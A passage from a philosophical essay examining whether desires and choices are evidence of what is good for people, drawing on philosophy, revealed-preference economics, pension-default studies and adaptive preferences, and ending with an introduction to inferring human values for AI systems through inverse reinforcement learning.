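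Kriegel suggests treating desires in the same way. On his proposal, wanting to do something is by itself a reason to do it, though other considerations can defeat that reason. If you feel like scratching your ear, that is enough to make scratching it reasonable. Kriegel thinks the proposal would remove an old difficulty in ethics, that of explaining what could make it better to feed hungry cats than to torture them for fun. If desires justify actions by default, someone who wants to feed the cats needs no further justification.

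The obvious objection is that some desires are wicked. Jean Kambanda, Rwanda's prime minister during the 1994 genocide, wanted to incite the killing, and it is hard to believe that this desire gave him any reason to do so. Kriegel gives three replies. The desire may have given Kambanda a reason, but one that was overwhelmingly outweighed. Our intuitions may be too coarse to distinguish a negligible reason from no reason. Or something may have cancelled the reason altogether, as an undercutting defeater cancels evidence.

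These replies may save the principle from Kambanda, but they weaken the case for it. A man who wants to torture the cats also has a reason by default. So if feeding them is better, something must defeat his reason, and we can't learn what it is from Kriegel's principle. If the defeater has to come from the man's other desires, a consistent sadist may have none. If it comes from somewhere else, we still need the independent account of right and wrong that the principle was supposed to make unnecessary. Kriegel says he has only limited confidence in the view.

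Even if Kriegel is right that a desire makes an action reasonable, we can't conclude that desires are evidence of value, because a desire could do this without indicating anything about what is desired. For example, someone who feels like scratching her ear doesn't learn from this how good it is to scratch ears.

### The force of a desire

Karl Schafer offers a different explanation of how desires bear on action in "Perception and the Rational Force of Desire" (2013). Shaw (2021) describes Schafer's comparison with perception in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*. When someone looks out and sees rain, truth is involved only because her experience presents the rain as really there. She doesn't also see that it is *true* that it is raining. Similarly, Schafer thinks, a desire to go for a walk presents the walk with "imperatival" force, as something one ought to do, and need not include the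 thought that walking is good. An intention to go for a walk has the same content and force, so forming the intention is just endorsing what the desire already presents, as a person may accept what she sees.

If Nora's desire presents pottery as something to do, she can go straight from that desire to intending to do it. But to conclude that pottery is good, she must also assume that the things her desires present this way are generally worth doing.

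Shaw objects that Schafer hasn't explained what imperatival force is. Schafer's account depends on a difference between presenting a walk *as* good and presenting it as *true* that a walk is good, so we need to know what that difference is. Shaw makes the same complaint about Tenenbaum's claim that desires involve an inclination to hold something good. The alternative is to make goodness or reasons part of what the desire represents, as Scanlon does, but that brings back the difficulty about toddlers. Shaw gives the example of Uma, a child too young to have the concept of a reason. It would be strange if an adult's desire for ice cream could make choosing it rational but Uma's could not.

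Shaw tries to explain the force of a desire through biology:

1. We have mechanisms that produce and adjust our desires. They exist because they led our ancestors to eat, drink, flee and mate.
2. Their function is therefore to motivate us towards outcomes that serve such needs, much as the function of sight is to represent things as they are.
3. When a standing desire becomes conscious, it directs attention and prompts a response. If you pass a punnet of strawberries and want some, your attention keeps returning to how red and plump they are, and you feel an impulse to treat this as a reason to eat them.
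4. People do have reasons to eat, drink and meet their other basic needs. So a system with this function is a competence at responding to reasons, as an archer's skill is a competence at hitting a target.
5. When such a desire moves someone to act, she is using this competence, which makes her action rational even if it sometimes misses.

Uma can have this competence without thinking about reasons. Shaw's account also explains why desires would have any connection with what is good for us, an explanation the perceptual view needs.

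However, the account gives us grounds to trust only some desires. Shaw assumes that we have reasons to meet our basic needs, and doesn't argue that the system picks out reasons of other kinds. Shaw also accepts that people can develop basic desires to accumulate money, take drugs or visit Mars, and it is much less clear that evolution made us competent about those. A mechanism also serves its function only in conditions like those in which it evolved. For example, a taste for sweet things is a poor guide to food in a supermarket, though it was a good one when sugar was scarce.

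### Could a coin do the same job?

Archer argues that even if desires represent their objects as good, they don't give us reasons in the way perceptions do. A process can favour one answer without being evidence for it. If you were in a windowless room and someone asked whether it was rainy, overcast or sunny outside, you could pick an answer with a counting rhyme. Even if the rhyme landed on "overcast" and it was overcast, the rhyme wouldn't be evidence of the weather.

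Archer tests a mental state by asking whether a rhyme or a coin toss could replace it without changing what is rational. If you look out of the window and see rain, it is rational to believe that it is raining, but it wouldn't be if a rhyme replaced that experience. Suppose instead that a small branch is about to fall within reach, and you have no reason to catch it and no reason not to. If you feel a desire to catch it, you may rationally decide to. If you have no desire either way, you may just as rationally toss a coin and follow the result. Archer concludes that a coin toss could replace the desire.

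One might reply that tossing the coin makes sense only if you already want to do one thing or the other, and that this broader desire supplies the reason. Archer answers that even if a broad desire and a coin could together justify a specific intention, desires would still differ from perceptions, because a broad perception can't justify a specific belief in this way. Suppose you can see through a thin curtain that it is raining, snowing or sleeting, but you can't tell which. You would not be justified in using a rhyme to pick snow and then believing that it is snowing.

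But Archer's example may only show a difference between believing and acting. Believing something without evidence is irrational, but doing something harmless for no reason is not. When nothing counts for or against catching the branch, any way of deciding will do. To test this, suppose the branch is sticky with sap, so there is a small reason not to catch it. If you badly want to catch it, it may still be rational to put up with sticky hands. If you don't care at all, it would be silly to put up with them because a coin came up heads. So the coin can't replace the desire here. Archer could reply that the fun of catching the branch, not your desire to catch it, justifies the sticky hands. But then you have at least learned from your desire that catching it would be fun.

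Archer's argument is also about reasons to intend things, not reasons to believe that they are good. Nobody would conclude from a coin toss that catching the branch would be good. So if desires are evidence of value, then in Archer's own terms a coin can't replace a desire as a reason for that belief. His examples don't settle whether desires are evidence of value.

### Ruth's legs and the can of paint

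Most defenders of the perceptual view say that a desire gives a person some justification for thinking that what they want is good, but never enough to rule out error. In *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, McCormack (2022) thinks desires can sometimes give enough. In his example, Ruth is on a long flight and her legs ache. She wants to stretch them into the aisle, immediately judges that the relief is a reason to do so, and stretches.

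McCormack contrasts Ruth with a man who sees a car in the driveway and judges that his spouse is home. The man should say "probably", because his spouse sometimes leaves the car behind. Ruth doesn't need that qualification. If asked why she stretched, she can say "I just wanted to", and further questions would puzzle her. If stretching brought no relief, she would be surprised and think her desire had misled her, whereas the man would not be especially surprised to find the house empty. McCormack concludes that Ruth's desire seems to give her conclusive justification.

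But other desires seem to provide no evidence that the thing wanted is good. Suppose Ruth suddenly wants to drink a can of paint, and the desire baffles her. She knows that paint tastes awful and would make her ill. She doesn't seem to have even a slight reason to drink it.

Theories on which desires create reasons can explain the flight case, since Ruth can hardly be wrong about a reason that her own desire creates. The paint case is harder for them. Mark Schroeder accepts that Ruth would have a reason to drink the paint, though one of almost no weight, just as we all have a tiny reason to eat our cars for the iron. Other philosophers say that only the desires a person would have in ideal conditions create reasons. This may avoid giving Ruth a reason to drink the paint, but she can't tell from her desire to stretch whether she would still have it in ideal conditions, so she ought to say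 "probably" after all. On the usual perceptual view, her desire for paint misrepresents it as good. But defenders of that view normally assume that accurate and inaccurate desires justify beliefs equally well, so they too must conclude that Ruth should say "probably" in the flight case.

McCormack rejects this assumption. He thinks every desire is either an awareness of value or an illusion of value, depending on whether our capacity for picking out value works well or misfires. On the flight, it works well, and Ruth is aware of the value of the relief in a way that leaves no room for error. Her desire involving the paint only seems to be an awareness of value because the capacity has misfired, so she is entitled to ignore it.

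McCormack thinks Ruth can know that her desire is an awareness of value, even though an illusion can feel just the same. He compares her to a zoo visitor who can know that she is looking at a zebra, even if she couldn't tell it from a cleverly painted mule. But he allows that misleading information could take away Ruth's knowledge. If she wrongly came to believe that her desire to stretch was an illusion, she ought to set it aside, although it would still be an awareness of value.

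Ruth's flight is an unusually favourable case, because she can feel the ache and has stretched her legs thousands of times. Railton's law graduate was in a much worse position when she dreamed of a partnership. McCormack's account also gives limited help to someone who has yet to decide how far to trust a desire. On this account, they may be certain if the desire is an awareness of value, but they need to know how likely that is. The account is similarly limited for a passenger who sees Ruth shifting in her seat, because his only access to the value of her relief is through the fact that she wants it.

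### Could value cause desire?

A rose looks red to us partly because it is red. If value does not influence what we want in a similar way, it seems that our desires could match it only by luck. Oddie writes, in a passage that Chappell quotes, "Values can affect us, causally", and he thinks this is how we come to know about them.

However, other causes seem to explain our desires without any role for value. If Nora drinks tea on a cold day and wants it more often afterwards, the warmth, the caffeine and her nerves appear to explain the change completely. Oddie borrows a solution from Stephen Yablo's work on the mind. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet tile. The tile's redness can still cause the peck, because scarlet is just a specific shade of red. Yablo thinks that a thought may be related to a brain state as red is to scarlet. If goodness is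 related to warmth and the like in the same way, the tea's goodness can also cause Nora to want it more.

Desires can be evidence of goodness only if goodness is a genuine property and not an arbitrary list of things we happen to approve of. Oddie proposes that if two things share a genuine property, everything between them in the relevant respects has it too. Red passes this test because any shade between two reds is red, but "red or yellow" fails because orange lies between red and yellow. Chappell doubts that we can make sense of what lies "between" two just acts, and thinks the test is too easy to pass because, for almost any moral concept, we can find two cases so similar that the concept applies to everything between them.

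The tea Nora will drink tomorrow also can't cause her to want it today. But one thing can be evidence of another without being its effect. A falling barometer is evidence that it will rain because low pressure both makes the barometer fall and brings rain. Desires could be evidence of value in the same way if something both makes certain things good for us and makes us want them. Our evolutionary history is the obvious candidate, but Sharon Street thinks it is a reason to reject realism about value.

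In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), Street argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value. People everywhere tend to care about their survival and their children, and it is easy to see why ancestors who cared about these things left more descendants. A realist who thinks that value is independent of our attitudes must say how this influence relates to the truth about value:

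- If there is no relation, evolution has pushed our evaluations about without regard to the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but it would be a remarkable coincidence.
- If there is a relation, the realist presumably thinks that our ancestors did better because they could detect what was good. Street replies that science has a better explanation. Caring about one's children leads to looking after them, and this helps them to survive whether or not it is good.

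Street concludes that value depends on our evaluative attitudes, so she isn't arguing that we know nothing about value. If what is good for Nora depends on what she would want on reflection, the fact that evolution shaped her wants doesn't make them unrelated to what is good for her.

Realists such as David Enoch reply that the match need not be a coincidence. Suppose that survival is usually good, or at least that what promotes it usually is. Evolution made us want what promotes survival, so it made us want things that are usually good, even though their goodness played no part in selection. This is how the barometer works, and Shaw's account depends on a similar assumption. Street would say that the realist is assuming that survival is good, a belief evolution would have given us whether or not it was true.

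The realist can answer that we are no better off with sight, since we have to use our eyes to study how eyes evolved. But sight differs from desire in a way that favours Street. We have to mention the cliffs and predators our ancestors saw to explain why good eyesight helped them, but we can explain why loving their children helped them without mentioning that children are worth loving.

I think the realist's reply works best for desires connected with basic needs and pain. If we grant only that agony is bad and health is good, we can see why many of our simplest desires should be roughly accurate. The reply gives much less support to desires for status or revenge. These desires may have helped our ancestors just as much, but a realist who wants to trust them needs some other reason to think that status and revenge are good.

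### How much evidence?

Evidence comes in degrees. How strongly a desire supports the conclusion that its object is good depends on how much more likely the desire is if the object is good than if it isn't. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the desire if the thing is good ÷ chance of the desire if it isn't)

Suppose a pottery class has an even chance of being good, and Nora has a 60% chance of wanting to take it if it is good and a 30% chance if it isn't. Because she is twice as likely to want to take it if it is good, learning that she wants to take it should move our odds that it is good from even to 2 to 1. Out of 200 such classes, half of them good, she would want to take 60 of the good ones and 30 of the others, so two-thirds of the classes she wanted to take would be good.

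If ten people each independently came to want to take the class, we multiply the odds by 2 ten times, which raises them to 1,024 to 1. "Independently" means that once we know whether the class is good, learning that one person wants to take it doesn't change how likely the next person is to want to.

Now suppose that the ten people want to take the class because they all saw the same advertisement. If good classes are twice as likely to have a persuasive advertisement, the first person's desire takes the odds to 2 to 1, as before. It also shows that the advertisement works, so we should expect almost everyone else who saw it to want to take the class. If the chance that each of them does is 97% when the class is good and 96% when it isn't, the other nine desires together multiply the odds by (0.97 ÷ 0.96)⁹, or only about 1.1. All ten desires therefore give odds of about 2.2 to 1, barely more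 than the first desire alone.

Counting only the people who want to take the class also overstates the evidence that it is good. With Nora's figures, the chance that someone doesn't want to take it is 40% if it is good and 70% if it isn't, so each such person multiplies the odds that it is good by 4/7. If ten people independently want to take the class and ten others don't, the odds are less than 4 to 1.

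| What we learn | Multiply the odds by | Odds that the object is good |
|---|---|---|
| One person wants it | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| Ten people want it independently | 2¹⁰ | 1,024 to 1 |
| Ten people want it after one advertisement | about 2.2 | about 2.2 to 1 |
| Ten want it and ten don't, all independently | about 3.8 | about 3.8 to 1 |
| One person has a craving that is equally likely either way | 1 | 1 to 1 |

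The craving in the last row gives no evidence, however intense it is. If Street is right about the realist's position, no desire is evidence of independent value. A desire can even be evidence that its object is bad. If a gambler is twice as likely to want another bet when betting would be bad for him as when it would be good, then his wanting one lowers the odds that it would be good from even to 1 to 2.

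The starting odds matter as well. Suppose we put the odds against paint being good to drink at 9,999 to 1 before Ruth felt any desire for it. If her desire doubles the odds that it is good to drink, they are still about 5,000 to 1 against. This gives the perceptual view a simpler way to handle the paint than McCormack's, because Ruth's desire may be some evidence and still make no practical difference.

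The calculation identifies several defeaters:

- Independent evidence shows that the thing is bad. Nora's doctor might tell her that clay dust would aggravate her asthma.
- Something would have produced the desire whether or not its object was good, as a hypnotist or an addiction might.
- Many people's desires have a single source, such as an advertisement, a review or a shared upbringing.
- The desire rests on a belief that we have already taken into account, as when Nora is drawn to pottery only because she thinks potters are serene.
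- We have heard from the people who want the thing and not from those who don't.
- Conditions have changed since the desire was a good guide, as they have for our taste for sugar.

Only the doctor's warning is a rebutting defeater. The others are undercutting.

Estimating a figure like 2 in real life is harder. Nora might keep a diary of evenings out, including those she didn't look forward to. Suppose she had been keen on 24 of the 40 evenings that turned out to be worthwhile, and on 12 of the 40 that didn't. She was then twice as likely to have been keen before a worthwhile evening as before one that wasn't. But this compares her desires with her own later verdicts. If she enjoys evenings that do her no good and afterwards counts them as worthwhile, the diary will make her desires look more accurate than they are.

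## What do a person's choices show about what is good for them?

Nora can keep a diary of what she wants, but an economist usually sees only what she buys or signs up for. Economists routinely infer people's preferences from such choices, and then infer what is good for people from those preferences. For instance, they estimate how much good a park does from how much people spend travelling to it.

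### From choice to preference

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that relied only on what they buy. If Nora buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. The theory requires that she not later reveal the opposite preference, a condition economists call the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference.

Two shopping trips are enough to break it. Suppose Nora spends £12 a week on tea and cake, and the prices change:

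| | Price of a tea | Price of a cake | What she buys | What it costs | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 teas, 5 cakes | £12 | £9 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 5 teas, 2 cakes | £12 | £9 |

In each week, she could have bought the other week's basket and kept £3. So her choices reveal that she prefers each basket to the other, which is impossible if her preferences stayed the same. If she had bought eight teas and two cakes in the first week, and two teas and eight cakes in the second, she would have passed the test, because each basket would have cost £18 at the other week's prices.

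Amartya Sen, who began criticising this approach in the 1970s, argued that we can't interpret such patterns without knowing why people choose as they do. In one of his examples, a dinner guest takes no fruit when there is one apple left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. She wants an apple both times but thinks it rude to take the last one. Her choices look inconsistent only if we describe her options as "an apple" and "nothing". Sen calls it "commitment" when people act on a duty even if it leaves them worse off. If the news that someone is being tortured makes you ill, you may feel better once you have helped to stop it. But if you help only because you think torture is wrong, your choice may leave you worse off and show nothing about your own good.

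Choices also depend on beliefs. Sen imagines someone who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but who would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns from the offer of cocaine what kind of visit it would be. Romeo drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, and we would be wrong to conclude that he prefers death to a life with her. People also choose out of habit. A man who orders the same sandwich every day may not have compared it with the others for years, so his order may not show which one he would now prefer.

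An economist can answer some of these examples by describing the options more fully. Taking the last apple is then a different option from taking one of two, so the guest's choices are consistent. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that if the description of each option includes every feature of the situation, each option will be available only once, and we will learn nothing useful from people's choices. So somebody has to decide which features matter.

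Others reply that "preference" is just a name for a pattern in someone's choices, so there is no hidden mental state that we could get wrong. Beck argues in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that recent philosophical defences of the theory fail. Even if this defence succeeded, we would need another reason to think that people are better off when they get what they prefer, since a pattern of choice may come from duty, error or habit.

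### Joining a pension plan by doing nothing

In 1998, a large American company began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a retirement savings plan, at 3% of their pay unless they opted out. Before that, new employees had to sign up. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that 49% of employees hired in the year before the change took part in the plan, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after.

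Employees in both groups were free to save or not. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 37 in every 100 employees would have been in the plan under one rule and out of it under the other. Someone who inferred their preferences from their choices alone would conclude that they preferred saving under one rule and not saving under the other. Many of the employees the company enrolled also kept the contribution rate and investment fund it had picked for them, though few earlier employees had chosen that combination themselves.

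Madrian and Shea attribute the results partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. An employee who takes it as advice is like Sen's visitor, because the way the company presents the options changes what she believes about them. Inertia needn't involve inconsistent preferences either. Suppose being in the plan is worth $100 to an employee in her first year, but changing her enrolment would cost her the equivalent of $250 in time and trouble. She will stay in if the company puts her in and stay out if it doesn't. These two choices show only that being in the plan is worth between −$250 and $250 to her.

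The $250 figure comes from a model by Taha Choukhmane, described in *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024). In the model, new employees have little reason to join quickly, partly because they lose some of the employer's contributions if they leave early. But the figure helps the model fit what employees do, and we can't tell from it whether filling in a form is really so unpleasant or whether people just put it off.

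We learn more from people's choices by watching for longer. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, charts participation in retirement plans among employees hired without automatic enrolment. About 25% took part after one month, and 80% after 20 months. Choi, Laibson and their colleagues studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. A projection from first-year contributions suggested that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. But employees hired before the change later catch up, many people refuse the yearly increases, and those who change jobs often forfeit employer contributions or withdraw their savings. On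 average, people cashed out 42% of their balances when they left a firm. When the researchers allowed for these later events, the estimated increase fell to 0.6% of income.

So the default had a large effect on what employees did at first and a much smaller one on how much they saved in the end. The early choices are therefore poor evidence of what people prefer, and what they do after several chances to change is somewhat better evidence. But the later choices still don't show what is good for them. Someone who cashes out her pension may need the money for rent, or she may regret it at seventy.

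### From preference to welfare

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that people are better off simply because they get what they prefer. People often have preferences about others' lives, and false beliefs may lead them to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman (2012), in the book chapter *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, extends this point to preferences that are informed and rational. A mother may know exactly what she will lose by putting her daughter first, prefer to do it anyway, and be worse off as a result.

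*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports the opposite position, that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. Supporters of this position, a relative of the desire-fulfilment theory, could set aside the mother's preference because it isn't about her own life. But they would still say that an informed preference about one's own life can't be mistaken, whereas Hausman and McPherson treat it only as evidence, which can mislead.

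Hausman and McPherson think people's choices are good evidence of what is good for them when those people are self-interested, well informed and good judges of what benefits them. Someone choosing a winter coat usually meets all three conditions. She is choosing for herself, she knows how cold her walk to work is, and she has worn coats before, so an official who picked a coat for her would probably do worse.

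Two of these conditions resemble the absence of a defeater for a desire. If Nora doesn't know that tea reacts with her medicine, or if tiredness has affected her judgement, her preference for tea is much weaker evidence that tea is good for her, though it may still be. The self-interest condition is different, because the mother's preference isn't evidence about her own good even if it is accurate about her daughter's and there is nothing wrong with how she formed it.

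The two approaches also differ when we know very little. According to phenomenal conservatism, Nora may trust an appearance of value unless she has a defeater. Hausman and McPherson's economist needs some reason to think that people are good judges of the matter. When thousands of people choose between complicated insurance policies, for example, the economist may have no evidence that anything has distorted their preferences, but also no reason to think they can tell which policy will serve them best.

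On Hausman's account, someone prefers tea to coffee if she ranks tea higher after thinking about everything she considers relevant to their value. A preference in this sense is closer to Gregory's belief about reasons than to an appearance. A smoker may crave a cigarette and still prefer not to smoke. Her preference is then better evidence than her craving, because she has already discounted the craving in forming it. But if she smokes anyway, an economist observes that choice and not her preference.

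Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that nobody has shown that self-interested preferences are reliable enough for economists' purposes, or that they are the best evidence available. A town deciding between a clinic and a swimming pool could ask what residents prefer, but it could also look at how long they live and how often they are ill. Hausman and McPherson's supporters can reply that health records cover only one part of a person's good, whereas a preference may take account of all of it. Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives would also cover everything, but Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, note that the answers depend partly on whatever people happen to be thinking about at the time. The weaknesses of these alternatives are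 a good reason to keep using preferences, but not a reason to ignore the health records.

Using people's preferences to learn what is good for them may also be circular. We can find out whether people are good judges of their own good only if we already know something about it, and in that case we may not need their preferences. Hausman and McPherson want welfare economics to be independent of any philosophical theory of well-being, and we can check many judgements without one. Everyone agrees that it is bad for people to be in pain or to lose their homes, so we can test how well people choose medicines or mortgages. If they choose well, we can trust them on similar matters that we haven't tested. But this is little help with decisions such as whether to have children, where people disagree about what would count as choosing well.

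When economists measure preferences by what people will pay, the amounts also depend on how much money people have. A rich man may pay £50 for a bottle of wine, while a poor woman can't spend more than £5 on medicine. Each payment may be good evidence that the buyer is better off with the purchase than with the money, but the amounts don't show that the wine does more good than the medicine.

### Keeping only the rankings that no choice reverses

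When someone's choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel propose to rank options only where those choices agree. On their rule, one option ranks above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They distinguish the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation, such as which option is the default, that may influence a choice but that an adviser treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare.

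One of their examples has three options. Let them be drinks, and suppose that Nora chooses as follows:

| Drinks on offer | What Nora chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea and cocoa | Tea |
| Cocoa and coffee | Cocoa |
| Tea and coffee | Coffee |
| Tea, cocoa and coffee | Tea |

One rule ranks one option above another if a person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a woman never takes cocoa when she could have tea, and never takes coffee when she could have cocoa. The rule ranks tea above cocoa and cocoa above coffee. But it leaves tea and coffee unranked, because she chose coffee when only those two were on offer and tea when all three were. If a café has only tea and coffee, an adviser who follows the rule can't say that either would be a mistake.

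If we knew only her first three choices, tea would rank above cocoa, cocoa above coffee, and coffee above tea, so the ranking would form a circle with no best drink. Her choice from the full menu breaks the circle. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never produces a circle if we know what the person would choose from every finite set of options. They also prove that any other rule that never overrules people's choices leaves at least as many pairs of options unranked.

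The rule ranks joining the pension plan against not joining for some employees but not for others. If the employees hired before and after the change were alike, and if nobody left the plan because the company had enrolled them, then it ranks joining higher for the 49 in every 100 who would join under either default. It ranks not joining higher for the 14 who would stay out under either default, and it leaves the two options unranked for the remaining 37. We can't tell who these 37 are, because each employee faced only one of the two defaults. The company also has to pick a default, and the rule can't be used to determine which would be better for them.

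A more serious limitation is that people can be consistently wrong. If Nora has misread the leaflet for her medicine, she may choose tea over cocoa every time, and the rule will rank tea higher even though it harms her. Similarly, one of the two equal Müller-Lyer lines looks longer from every distance. Consistency shows that a choice doesn't depend on an irrelevant feature of the occasion, but it can't reveal a mistake that affects every choice.

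Bernheim and Rangel allow an adviser to leave out choices made in circumstances that confuse or manipulate people. But someone has to decide which choices those are. In an experiment that Infante and his co-authors discuss, workers chose a free snack to receive at a particular time the following week. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. We might exclude the afternoon choices because hunger makes food look better than it is, or the earlier ones because people who have just had lunch forget how much they enjoy a chocolate bar when they are hungry. Both arguments depend on something other than the choices themselves.

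### Trying to remove the mistakes

A more ambitious approach is to work out what people would prefer if they made no mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the example of a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The manager can't avoid influencing them, because something has to go at the front. Thaler and Sunstein think she should arrange the food to make the customers better off by their own standards, which means roughly by what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Critics call this "preference purification".

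Correcting people's choices for mistakes works well when there is an independent way to identify a mistake. If two companies supply the same electricity, a household that buys from the more expensive one has almost certainly misunderstood the tariffs. But an experiment with coffee mugs offers no such check. When students chose between a mug and various sums of money, their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. When students received the mug first and were asked what they would sell it for, the median was $7.12. An economist who thinks that people exaggerate losses could divide the selling price by about 2.3 and conclude that the mug is worth $3.12 to them. But the data are also consistent with the view that people appreciate a mug fully only when they imagine giving it up, in which case $7.12 is the better figure.

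Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification assumes that each of us contains an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that our psychology prevents this agent from acting on them. They find no evidence of such an agent. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking. But slow thinking evolved later and often assists the fast kind, so we have no reason to expect it to produce a complete set of consistent preferences on its own.

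They support this with a thought experiment:

1. Joe takes cake if it is at the front of the counter, and fruit if the fruit is at the front.
2. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, but also unlimited intelligence, information, memory and self-control.
3. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. But knowing this needn't tell him which matters more, so his reasons may not settle which to have.
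4. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. If his reasons settle nothing, he makes no error in following that inclination.
5. So removing Joe's errors may not remove the influence of the counter, and Joe may have no hidden preference for the manager to discover.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replies that we can talk about what someone would prefer if she made no errors without supposing that there is a rational agent inside her. His example is a woman who cares about her health and knows sugar is bad for it, but sometimes binges on cake and always regrets it. It is reasonable to say she would prefer fruit if she were rational. Infante and colleagues (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that he still relies on an inner rational agent. Their answer seems too strong for this case, since the woman's regret and her concern for her health are ordinary facts about her.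 But it doesn't follow that Joe has similar attitudes that favour fruit over cake.

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) gives a version of the objection that doesn't depend on any claim about inner agents. Suppose someone looking for a flat cares about its size, the length of her commute and how close it is to nature. She prefers a medium flat to a small one because it is bigger and has a shorter commute. She prefers a large flat to the medium one because it is bigger and nearer to nature. But she prefers the small flat to the large one because it has a shorter commute and is nearer to nature. Her preferences form a circle, so if rationality requires consistency, she ought to change at least one of them.

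But she could become consistent by reversing any one of them, and the best flat depends on which she reverses. It is the small one if she reverses her preference between the small and medium-sized flats, the medium-sized one if she reverses her preference between the medium-sized and large flats, and the large one if she reverses her preference between the small and large flats. Thoma concludes that even if she ought to have precise preferences, there may be no one set she ought to have. An economist who picks a set for her isn't correcting a mistake by her own standards. Thoma thinks approaches like Bernheim and Rangel's avoid the problem because they can leave the flats unranked.

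A value realist could say that one of the flats is still better for her. But economists adopted preference purification because they wanted to defer to people's own judgement, and they would stop doing so if they relied on this fact.

### Wanting only what one can get

Neither repair deals with preferences that are consistent and involve no obvious error, but that people formed because they had little to choose from. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls these adaptive preferences, after the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. The fox changes his mind without noticing, and Elster distinguishes him from someone who deliberately trains herself to want only what she can have, as the Stoics recommended. As a partial test, Elster proposes that if someone wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, necessity can't have shaped her desire.

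Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her life. Men did lighter work for more pay, and only men could be promoted. Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. By going to work each morning, she showed that she preferred the job to having no wage. Her choice doesn't show whether she would have preferred skilled work, which nobody offered her. Even her contentment is weak evidence that the arrangement was good for her, because people in her position might well have learned to be content whether it was good or not.

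A person may also want something modest because it is good for them. Suppose two women each say they want only a one-room house. One has lived in a large house and found it a burden. The other has never had the chance to live in one, and neither has any woman she knows. The first woman's preference is good evidence that a small house suits her, because she would probably have kept the large one if it had suited her better. The second woman's preference is weaker evidence, because she might say the same thing even if a large house would be better for her.

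It therefore helps to see what people want once they have more options or know more about them. Nussbaum also describes badly nourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. We don't have to rely on these new desires alone, since we can check independently that dirty water makes people ill. This matters because a sceptic could say that the programme simply planted the desires, as an advertisement does.

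Adaptation is an undercutting defeater, so it doesn't show that the opposite of what someone wants would be good for her. If we discount the second woman's preference for a small house, we have no evidence yet that she should have a large one. An official who forgets this may replace her wishes with his own. To address this risk, Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) limits the term "adaptive preference" to preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that we don't think she would have formed in better ones. On this definition, a taste for a simple life isn't an adaptive preference, even if poverty produced it.

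Khader also warns that outsiders may mistake a bargain for a distorted preference. A woman who eats less than the rest of her family may believe that she deserves less. But she may instead be afraid of her husband, or have worked out that the family will lose its income if he is too weak to work. In those two cases, she may want more food as much as anyone would, and her choice shows only how bad her alternatives are, so teaching her self-respect would not help. Khader thinks that suspecting adaptation is a reason to talk to the person about what she wants and why, but does not justify overruling her.

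Nussbaum's own answer to the charge of paternalism is that governments should generally give adults the opportunity to live well and let them decide whether to take it. Someone who fasts for religious reasons eats as little as someone who is starving, but she could eat if she wished. If the village gets clean water, a woman who still prefers the old well can use it. Officials then need to know less about whose preferences are adaptive. The problem remains, though, when a village can afford clean water or electricity but not both, because the women's preferences are part of the evidence about which would do them more good.

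## What can a machine learn about value from human preferences?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Developers often try to work out what people value from records of what they do and choose, rather than by talking to them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 research papers on alignment and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

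Developers usually represent a person's preferences as a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person is assumed to want more. They may infer these numbers from people's behaviour or ask people to compare a system's answers.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers specify the reward, and the system finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most of it. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way. The programmers supply examples of behaviour, and the system looks for a reward function that would explain them. Suppose a household assistant records how Nora gets her morning drink:

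1. Its programmers describe the situations she may be in, what she can do in each and what will happen if she does it. For example, she can stop at a café two minutes away that sells only coffee, or walk for ten minutes to a tea shop.
2. The assistant records what she does each morning.
3. The programmers add an assumption about how her actions depend on what she wants.
4. The assistant searches for the reward function that makes her recorded actions most likely. If she usually walks to the tea shop, even in the rain, the function must give tea a higher reward than coffee and a shorter walk.
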